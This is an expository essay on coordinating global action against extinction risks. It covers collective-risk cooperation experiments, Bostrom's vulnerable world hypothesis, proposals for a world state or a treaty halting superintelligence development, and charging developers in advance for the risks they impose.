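Eradicating a disease is the standard example of a weakest-link problem. As long as smallpox survived in one country, it could return to the others. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, which the World Health Organization had no authority to end. If $q_i$ is the effort of country $i$, everyone's protection depends on the sum $q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N$ for an aggregate effort, but on $\min(q_1, q_2, \dots, q_N)$ for a weakest-link problem.

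Stopping every dangerous project has the same structure. Suppose the 1,000 laboratories from the earlier example, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, are spread evenly over 20 countries, and 19 of them ban the work. The yearly risk of extinction falls from 1% to 0.05% if the laboratories in those 19 countries close, but stays at 1% if they all move to the twentieth.

A partial ban can therefore help a great deal when each project adds a little risk and few projects move to countries without a ban. Safety then depends more on the countries' aggregate effort. As the danger of a single project grows, safety depends increasingly on the weakest link, the country that restricts projects least. If an experiment would kill everyone the first time anybody ran it, bans in 19 of 20 countries would protect nobody unless the last country also held back.

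The last country may also be the most mistaken, because the unilateralist's curse applies to governments as well as to scientists. The United Nations has 193 members. If each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging the experiment safe, the chance of at least one allowing it would be $1 - 0.99^{193}$, or about 86%.

Restraining research worldwide is in one way harder than eradicating a disease. The last country with smallpox wanted to be rid of it for the sake of its own people, whereas a country that still permits a profitable line of research faces less competition as others stop, so its reward for holding out may grow. It may also disagree about the danger, and under international law nobody can make it sign a treaty.

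Other countries could threaten to punish a government that allows a reckless experiment. Barrett argues that such a threat works only if it would hurt the offender enough and the others would be willing to carry it out. Canada and the United States can each credibly threaten to pollute the Great Lakes again if the other does, because cleaning up is worthwhile for each only if the other does the same. When many countries share a good, those that retaliate by withdrawing their own effort mostly hurt themselves. A government that responded to a reckless experiment by allowing one of its own would put its own people in more danger, so it would need some other penalty, such as a trade restriction.

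### Cooperation games in the laboratory

Experiments with paid volunteers give some idea of how people behave when they must pool money to avoid a shared disaster. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave them €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had collected €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group, and they knew this chance in advance.

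Five of ten groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90%, one of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. A player who paid a fair share of €20 kept the other €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €4 at 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Groups facing a 10% risk were therefore right to gamble, at least with money. Surprisingly, half the groups facing a 90% risk failed, although success would have left their members far better off.

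In that game everyone knew how much was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when nobody knows this. They had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member, and each member lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges weren't binding.

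When the players knew that 150 chips were enough, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. If nine players bought 15 chips each, the tenth could spend €6 on the last 15 and save everyone, or keep the €6 and lose €15. In both groups that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, and all ten groups succeeded when it could be anything from €10 to €20. Barrett had argued in a theoretical paper that in such a situation "nature herself enforces an agreement", because the fear of disaster makes everyone keep their promises.

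Cooperation collapsed when the number of chips needed to prevent disaster could be anything from 100 to 200. Above 100, each additional chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to its buyer. Every chip also paid each player €0.05, so an additional chip cost its buyer €1 but was worth €0.20 to her and €2 to the whole group. On average, players proposed a target of 166 chips, but their groups bought 77. Of the 100 players, 82 bought fewer chips than they had pledged, and all ten groups suffered the disaster.

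In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. In their model, if the loss is $X$, an expensive chip costs $c$ and each chip pays every member $b$, players can sustain cooperation only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

$$\frac{X}{c-b} = \frac{15}{1-0.05} \approx 15.8 \text{ chips.}$$

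| Chips needed to avoid the loss | Value of one more chip to a buyer who pays €1 | Result for ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None avoided it, and the best had a 7% chance |

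The values in the middle column explain the sudden change. Once a chip was worth less than €1 to the person buying it, no group bought enough to be safe. As the range widened further, more players bought only the ten cheap chips or none at all, and most did so when it ran from 100 to 200.

Later results are less clear-cut. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, ran a ten-round game with 750 people in groups of five. Uncertainty about the threshold lowered contributions when the threshold averaged three-quarters of the group's money, but made no significant difference when it averaged half. The earlier work they review mostly agrees with Barrett and Dannenberg, though it also suggests that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

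These findings seem discouraging for preventing extinction, since nobody knows how capable an AI system or how altered a virus would have to be before it could kill everyone. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that deep uncertainty already makes climate thresholds ineffective at triggering action. But the formula also gives a reason for hope, because cooperation can withstand more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. In the game where the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have made the expensive chips worth buying. Extinction is a far greater loss to any country than its share of the cost of prevention. However, governments have to believe in the danger. If they think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that a line of research could ever cause extinction, the loss counts for a thousandth as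 much in their decisions.

Half of Milinski's groups missed their target at a 90% risk, but results from small groups of students playing for money can't tell us how often treaties between governments would fail. Diplomats can bargain for years, offer payments and impose sanctions. They also answer to people at home who may want something different, whereas the students answered only to themselves. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepts that real negotiations are much more complex but maintains that the game captures the basic interaction. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that people who understand a danger and all want to avoid it can still fail to do so, even without lobbying, secrecy or ignorance.

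*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better in the game when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, although this did not sway determined free riders. While Anna Dreber, then a researcher at Harvard, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn and do better if they played again, countries that failed to prevent extinction could not try again.

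In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 players into six "countries" of three, a design closer to international politics. In a version where each country elected a representative, selfish players tended to win the elections. They paid less than their share, and the fairer players made up most of the difference. Countries can compensate for each other in this way on climate change, by cutting their own emissions further when another has not, but when a single project is enough to kill everyone, no amount of restraint elsewhere makes up for the one country that allows it.

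## The case for global policing or a halt

If one permissive country can undo everyone else's restraint, a natural remedy is an authority that no country can defy. Proposals range from a world state with near-total surveillance to a treaty to halt a single technology. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for the more drastic proposals, although he does not recommend them.

### The urn of inventions

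In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and nobody can put a ball back. Some critics doubt that invention works like this, and Bostrom allows that people may get clues about a ball's colour before they draw it.

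In his main example, physics is different and a nuclear bomb needs only some glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make.

Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and so spread the secret further. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students and staff would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Once the method was public, nobody could have rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities, and governments would have used police raids and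 constant surveillance to save the rest.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. First, states have a limited ability to police in advance, so they cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

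He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of the population is now about 1.2 billion people, far short of extinction. He chose this threshold because a disaster of that size would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology could ever kill everyone.

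### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls "easy nukes" a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people willing to cause mass destruction, will probably devastate civilisation. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

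In "safe first strike", the danger comes from powerful states with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, each superpower hid missiles on submarines, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear of being attacked first could have been enough to start a war. Bostrom says a race to build superintelligent AI could create the same type of vulnerability.

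In the "worse global warming" scenario, millions of people each do a little harm. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might face 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C, but each driver and factory owner would still gain by emitting more. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into a different form of matter. Nobody intends harm or is racing a rival, and even a well-coordinated world would have run the experiment because it had misjudged the risk.

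| Type | Example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | A few people who want destruction | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states with ordinary motives | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | Millions of people who each do slight damage | Global governance, plus closer policing if the damaging acts are hard to observe |
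| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | More caution, if less careful people don't then go ahead |

Bostrom considers gentler remedies before he turns to policing and governance. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in its own right. Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help less than one might expect, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose that 10,000 people are willing, and that the number required could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the willing to 5,000 saves civilisation only if the technology needs more than 5,000 attackers, and the chance of that is

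$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{4} \approx 7.5\%.$$

Bostrom's own estimate is that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by 5 or 10%.

To show what effective policing might involve, Nick Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

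### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that it gives people a reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, roughly in proportion to its probability, but not that they should do so all things considered. He discusses the drawbacks only briefly because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. Some have read him as an advocate anyway. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a liberal reply to Bostrom, complained that the reply argued against him as if he held positions that he only analyses.

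The powers Bostrom has in mind are narrower than total control. Police would have to suppress only what a very large majority strongly opposes, and a global authority would have to resolve only disputes that could devastate civilisation. However, his argument does not require that authority to be democratic or even fully legitimate. He accepts that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would meet the conditions of his hypothesis.

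His more modest, practical suggestions include better tracking of dangerous biological materials, background checks for staff in some laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. He also wants researchers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He thinks these measures would cover only some dangers, perhaps temporarily, and that only the larger changes might protect against dangers in general.

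In the most contentious part of the paper, Bostrom considers building a surveillance system before it is needed and leaving most of it switched off. If a blogger explained tomorrow how anyone could cause mass destruction, governments might have only hours or days to respond, too little time to build a reliable system. He admits that having one ready would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on.

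### Huemer's argument from cheap destruction

Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Michael Huemer is a philosopher who, until recently, thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism. He notes that as technology advances, people can produce larger effects with less money, time and skill, and that almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. For example, a cheap device that let a non-expert design the perfect kitten would also let him design a virus as contagious as COVID-19 and as deadly as AIDS. If the trend continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and Huemer argues that among 8 billion people, somebody would do it.

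That last step requires very little pessimism about human nature. If one person in a billion were willing to cause human extinction, the chance that nobody among 8 billion would be willing is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. For a 99% chance of survival, fewer than one person in 800 billion could be willing.

Huemer considers three responses. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, which has worked so far because there are few of them, but they may not foresee every new one. Engineers could build defences, but they may not foresee the threat either, and attacking usually costs less than defending. When the Soviet Union considered a missile defence system, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara warned that the United States would build more missiles, because a missile costs less than stopping one. The third response is to watch everyone all the time, especially government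 officials. Huemer leaves a space for a better alternative and asks his readers to fill it in.

He argues for "a pretty intrusive state", and only because he cannot find another solution. Despite his title, he sees no interesting case for concentration camps, censorship or a ban on private property. Still, constant observation would end free government as most liberals understand it.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Destruction can keep getting easier without ever becoming so easy that one person could kill everyone, and Huemer says he doesn't know what technology would make this possible. One commenter suggested that civilisation might grow as fast as the power of its weapons and spread to other planets. Huemer answered that world-destroying technology looks much closer than permanent settlements on other planets, which seems right.

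### Would a world state end the danger?

Bostrom and Huemer leave open how the world might acquire a stronger government. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that some form of global governance will probably emerge and would greatly reduce extinction risk. They defend the "time of perils" hypothesis that extinction risk is unusually high now and will stay high for a few centuries, then fall permanently to a very low level. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If every century were that dangerous, the chance of such a catastrophe within a thousand years would be $1-(5/6)^{10}$, about 84%.

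Jebari and Adler use "a world system of governance" to mean institutions that settle disputes with recognised authority, make war between states much less likely and help states cooperate. It could be a single state with a monopoly on force or a union of closely connected states, somewhat like the European Union. It would reduce extinction risk mainly by ending rivalry between great powers, which build dangerous weapons and neglect safety because they fear one another. It could also tax or sanction countries that left the costs of prevention to others.

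Advocates of global policing draw on several theories of why such a system might emerge. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist, argues that people and states want recognition as equals as well as security, and that only a world state can guarantee everyone that recognition. He guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to form. Daniel Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made the old system of independent states unsafe, but he would divide control of the weapons among several authorities instead of giving it all to one. Liberal theorists expect trade and shared institutions to bind countries together gradually.

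The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that global unity would reduce the risk much. The American government already looks after about 4% of humanity, so a world government's incentive to protect everyone would be only about 20 times as strong. Jebari and Adler reply that most of the benefit would come from changing how states treat each other. That is a good answer for arms races, since a world government would have no rival, but it barely addresses laboratory accidents or lone attackers.

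The prediction that such a system will emerge is less convincing. Jebari and Adler note that world trade rose from about 25% of global GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but trade also grew quickly in the decades before the First World War. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argues that states won't peacefully submit to institutions that serve their rivals, and that oceans make world conquest too difficult. Jebari and Adler leave the first point to other scholars and answer the second by saying that modern forces can fight much further from home. But that only makes conquest more feasible, and a war of world conquest is one of the dangers that a world state is supposed to prevent. Even if Wendt is right about the 200 years, Ord's rate of risk would mean a 31% chance of catastrophe before the world state emerged.

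### Halting one technology

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want states to cooperate on a much narrower aim, which is to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. Soares would in principle rather charge developers for the risk in advance, but he turns to states because he doubts that the world could organise this. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an example of what states might sign. Researchers at MIRI have since published a fuller agreement, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likens to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

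*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, but people could keep using existing models.

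To enforce these limits, governments would track down the world's AI chips and inspect how their owners use them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, would take about two years to perform $10^{24}$ operations.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, but it would have to cover other countries too. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without stopping anyone else, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries that did not join would face export controls and possibly sanctions. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the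 project, which could be very dangerous if that country had nuclear weapons.

Controls on chips would not be enough, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 16 chips today would need about five after one year and less than one after three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong, so they want to ban research that makes AI more capable. Without such a ban, AI, which governments can now control by watching a few large buildings, could become a Type-1 vulnerability, in which they would have to watch everyone.

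A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods. To find secret projects, Scher has most confidence in ordinary intelligence work and in whistleblowers, who could receive money and asylum for their families. At companies that submit to monitoring, software could review all the code and flag forbidden experiments, and inspectors could interview researchers or search buildings at short notice. Scher also includes lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

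About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. A large secret project would be easier to notice, because researchers often need far more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, and perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do this work. Scher's informal guess is that a criminal ban would cut worldwide research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold reduction in the operations needed would take 10 to 100 years instead of one. But once AI systems can do the research, a secret project would need chips and hardly any people. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a ban.

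Governments are far from any such agreement. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments planned a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither has a means of enforcement or verification. The system for emergency notices was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said at a summit in China that month that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher and colleagues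 also assume that the parties will distrust each other, which is why much of their plan concerns verification.

### The danger of permanent tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that an authority strong enough to prevent extinction might also be strong enough to keep itself in power indefinitely. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He fears that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could help bring about a totalitarian one.

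80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that past totalitarian states have usually fallen to war, resistance or a failed succession. According to Caplan's summary on Econlib (2005), such a regime lasts only if the next generation of leaders still believes in it. While freer countries exist, it has to expose those future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice because there would be no outside world. Its subjects would also have nowhere else to go, which is one of the main objections in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*.

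Caplan's 5% is a guess, and 80,000 Hours got its figure of less than 1% from a highly simplified calculation. The case for a world government depends on how much it would add to the danger, which neither figure measures. Suppose it would cut the chance of extinction over the next thousand years from 20% to 10%, but raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 5% to 20%. The trade would be worthwhile only if the tyranny were less than two-thirds as bad as extinction. People who think life under a tyranny would be worth living might accept the trade, but those who expect mass suffering probably would not.

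Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, answers that anarchy has risks, just as government does. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only when several independent bodies agree and that shows officials only the information they need. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a much worse one from being built in a panic. These points are reasonable, but there would be no foreign rival to stop a world government from abolishing the independent bodies, and Bostrom leaves open how well the safeguards would work in practice.

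Caplan's argument is weaker against the proposed halt on AI, because the United States, China and other countries would remain separate and could still compete. Scher and colleagues also argue that the present race is the greater threat to freedom, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their agreement would still give governments powers they could abuse at home, and Scher warns that officials could use some of the verification methods for political repression.

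### States as builders of the worst weapons

Governments' record is another reason to distrust a remedy that strengthens them. After Szilard and Albert Einstein warned Washington about nuclear weapons, the United States built them. By 1986 the superpowers had about 70,000 warheads. Jebari and Adler note that the Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. No private group is known to have had a nuclear weapon. One commenter on Huemer's essay concluded that the state is itself an existential risk.

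Huemer agreed, but replied that this doesn't tell anyone how to stop a lone attacker, and that people need a solution to all the risks. Jebari and Adler answer more fully that states built these weapons because they feared their rivals, and a world authority would have no rivals. But this assumes that the world authority already exists. Until it does, stronger states could make matters worse. Bostrom acknowledges that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He also observes that surveillance is advancing much faster than global governance. If that continues, states may end up controlling their own citizens very well while still fearing one another. That would help against "easy nukes" but could make "safe first strike" more likely.

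### Mistakes in surveillance

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose a surveillance system identifies 99.9% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each dangerous person, and would still miss eight of the dangerous people.

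Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for every plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000, and the police would still jail 800,000 innocent people.

Huemer also describes milder responses. An officer could ask a suspect for an explanation, or the authorities could bar suspects from buying dangerous equipment. They could also require only people on a watch list to wear the tags. These measures would make false alarms much less harmful, but they would not catch the eight plotters the system missed. Civilisation would probably survive if each of the eight destroyed a city, but if any one of them could kill everyone, a 99% chance of survival would require a system that missed fewer than about one plotter in 800,000. Surveillance alone is therefore least adequate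 against weapons that could kill everyone, which are the ones Huemer fears most.

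## The case for charging for the risk in advance

Nate Soares supports a halt on AI only as a last resort. In principle, he would let people build dangerous technologies if they first paid everyone whose life they put at risk, an arrangement he calls "apocalypse insurance". Like other extinction insurance, it is charged before the event because nobody could collect afterwards. Researchers in Oxford have worked out a similar charge for risky biology, and Cristian Trout has designed one for AI developers.

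### Why an uncovered risk resembles theft

Soares starts from the principle, accepted by most defenders of free markets, that people should pay for the damage they do to others. A factory owner whose lead dust poisons the child next door, for example, owes the family compensation. But if he is judgment-proof (unable to pay what a court would award), he keeps the profit when nothing goes wrong, and his neighbours bear most of the loss when something does. Soares thinks this takes something from them without their permission, much as a thief would, even in years when no accident happens.

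For ordinary accidents, liability insurance can solve the problem. Suppose 100 firms are each worth $1 million, and each has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage. None could pay for an accident alone, but if each puts $100,000 into a common fund, the fund holds $10 million, enough for the one accident expected on average.

An ordinary insurance policy against extinction would give laboratories no reason to be more careful. The insurer would never have to pay a claim, because no one would be left to make one, so it could profitably sell the policy to reckless and careful laboratories alike for little more than the cost of the paperwork. The money therefore has to reach people while they are alive. Soares sees this payment as a trade in which someone who wants to risk other people's lives pays them now, and both sides can benefit if the project is valuable enough.

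Some libertarians reject the comparison with theft. The economist Murray Rothbard held that only a direct and immediate threat counts as aggression, which would exclude a disaster that might happen years from now. But this view seems to let a neighbour run almost any experiment, however dangerous, as long as the danger is uncertain and distant.

### The size of the premium

If a project has a yearly chance $p$ of killing everyone, and each of $N$ lives counts for $v$ dollars, the developer owes each person $pv$ a year. The total premium is

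$$p \times v \times N.$$

At $1 million per life, a one-in-a-million yearly risk costs $1 per person, or $8 billion in total, while a 1% risk costs $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Owed to each person | Total per year | How long $300 billion would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1 cents | $8 million | 37,500 years |
| 1 in a million | $1 | $8 billion | 37.5 years |
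| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $80 billion | Just under 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $80 trillion | About 33 hours |

A premium like this would greatly change what firms find worthwhile. In the earlier example, the owners of a $300 billion firm rejected a $10 million safety measure. With the premium, that measure would save them $8 billion.

If the yearly risk were above about 1 in 27,000, one year's premium would exceed the firm's entire value. The charge would then work as a ban until somebody found a safe enough method. Soares believes the risk from AI is large, so he expects that a proper premium would stop today's developers.

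### Objections to payment in advance

Some people would refuse the risk at any price. Someone might take a one-in-a-million chance of death for $1 but refuse a 10% chance for any sum, since money is no use to the dead. If everyone had to agree, these people could block the project, as in the earlier case of bargaining with 8 billion neighbours. A public authority could instead set one price for everybody, as governments do when they buy land for a railway. That would remove the veto but weaken Soares's comparison with trade, because some people would bear the risk without having consented. A standard price is easiest to defend when the risk is tiny and most people would probably settle for something close to it. For a 10% risk, the formula gives $100,000 per person, which many people would not consider fair compensation.

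Soares would also let developers pay partly with a share of the future wealth their technology creates, or by borrowing against it, but he sees difficulties. The wealth of a transformed future may not be theirs to give away. And if a more careful rival would deliver the same benefits five years later, the developer can offer only the value of having them five years sooner.

Such a promise could also cost nothing today. A company that expected to end up with 10% of all future wealth could offer to keep only 9%, and the promised 1% might nominally be worth more than any premium. The company could then carry on as before, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to enforce the promise. Refusing all such payments has a drawback too, because the premium might then stop a project with a 99.9% chance of making everyone rich. Requiring a substantial part of the premium in cash would at least make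 the company pay something for the risk while taking it.

Payment in shares has already reached American politics. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. A recent OpenAI paper revives Sam Altman's idea of a fund that would distribute the gains from owning AI capital. Both proposals would share the gains more widely without charging companies for the risk they create. A one-time tax gives a company no reason to be more careful after paying it.

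People could also invent externalities to restrict what others do. A man who dislikes his neighbours' way of life might claim that it will bring divine punishment on the whole city and demand payment. Courts can dismiss such a claim because most people roughly agree about what causes what. But even experts disagree about the risk of extinction, and the damages are so large that very small probabilities matter. At $1 million per life, a one in 8 billion chance of killing everyone would cost $1 million a year, and few biologists could prove that their work was safer than that. A hostile official could ruin a harmless laboratory by assigning it a risk that nobody could check. Charging only for a few kinds of work that are widely thought dangerous would prevent most of this abuse, though people would still argue about which kinds to include.

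The premium also does not compensate future people. If another trillion people could follow and each life were valued at $1 million, the premium on a one-in-a-million risk would rise from $8 billion to about $1 trillion. Soares would like premiums to reflect the value of the whole future, but he leaves open how anyone could collect for people who may never exist. A trust fund would pay only people who were born because humanity survived, and who therefore lost nothing. Charging for the risk to future people can still deter a developer, because the deterrent depends on how much the developer pays, not on who receives the money.

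Soares's basic principle, that nobody should be able to impose such a risk for free, holds despite these objections. He imagines people enforcing it by refusing to trade with anyone who runs uncovered risks, but he doesn't expect this to happen. The principle is not a policy, because it doesn't specify how much to charge for a particular project or who should collect the money.

### Adding the risk to the cost of a grant

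The Oxford plan for biology is closer to a policy. In 2012, researchers reported making strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said that this gain-of-function research, which is expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful, would improve vaccines and surveillance. Opponents feared an accident or deliberate misuse. The American government paused its funding for such work and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

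*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes that funders stop trying to measure the benefits of research. Specialists would price only the risk, and the funder would add that price to the cost of the grant. Scientists would then decide whether the project was worth its full cost, as they already do when the cost is only salaries and equipment.

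The plan relies on risks being easier to estimate than benefits. A laboratory accident can cause a pandemic only through a series of known steps, and accident records and disease models give at least a rough probability for each. The potential benefits may be impossible even to list. When scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, critics called the promised benefits vague, but the scientists later said the work had helped manage the 2009 flu pandemic.

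A project might need $2 million for staff and equipment and carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of letting a virus escape unnoticed. If an escaped virus has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is one, so at $1 million per life the risk adds $1 million to the grant. A safer project with a total cost of $2.5 million would then be cheaper, and the panel should choose the risky one only if its science is worth the extra $500,000. The charge also gives researchers a reason to look for precautions, since a $100,000 air filter that halved the risk would cut the charge by $500,000.

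The public in effect subsidizes laboratories that pay nothing for the risks their research creates. Farquhar and colleagues suggest raising research budgets to offset the new charges, so that the total amount of research stays about the same but risky projects no longer look artificially cheap. They want the risk considered before the work starts because checks at the end rarely stop anything. In a 2012 survey of 127 life science journals, none reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds.

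### The leak at Pirbright

Either insurers or a public body could set the price. For insurers to set it, the law would make laboratories liable for accidents even if they had been careful (strict liability) and require them to buy insurance. A public body would instead commission a risk assessment and collect the expected cost as a fee. An accident in England in 2007 shows what each approach could and could not have done.

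In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a farm in Surrey, near the Pirbright laboratories. According to the official review, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), the virus had most likely leaked from drains shared by the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine company Merial. Vehicles then carried contaminated soil towards the farm. The disease was confirmed at eight premises, and the authorities slaughtered 2,160 animals. The outbreak cost the environment department, Defra, about £47 million and the livestock industry about £100 million. The maximum fine for breaching the laboratories' licence was £5,000.

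People had known for years that the pipes needed replacing. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* quotes an independent review's finding that the institute, Merial and Defra had discussed the problem but the money had not been made available. Ministers denied that underinvestment was to blame, but the committee found the review more persuasive. Sound drains were a small public good, and each of the three could hope that another would pay.

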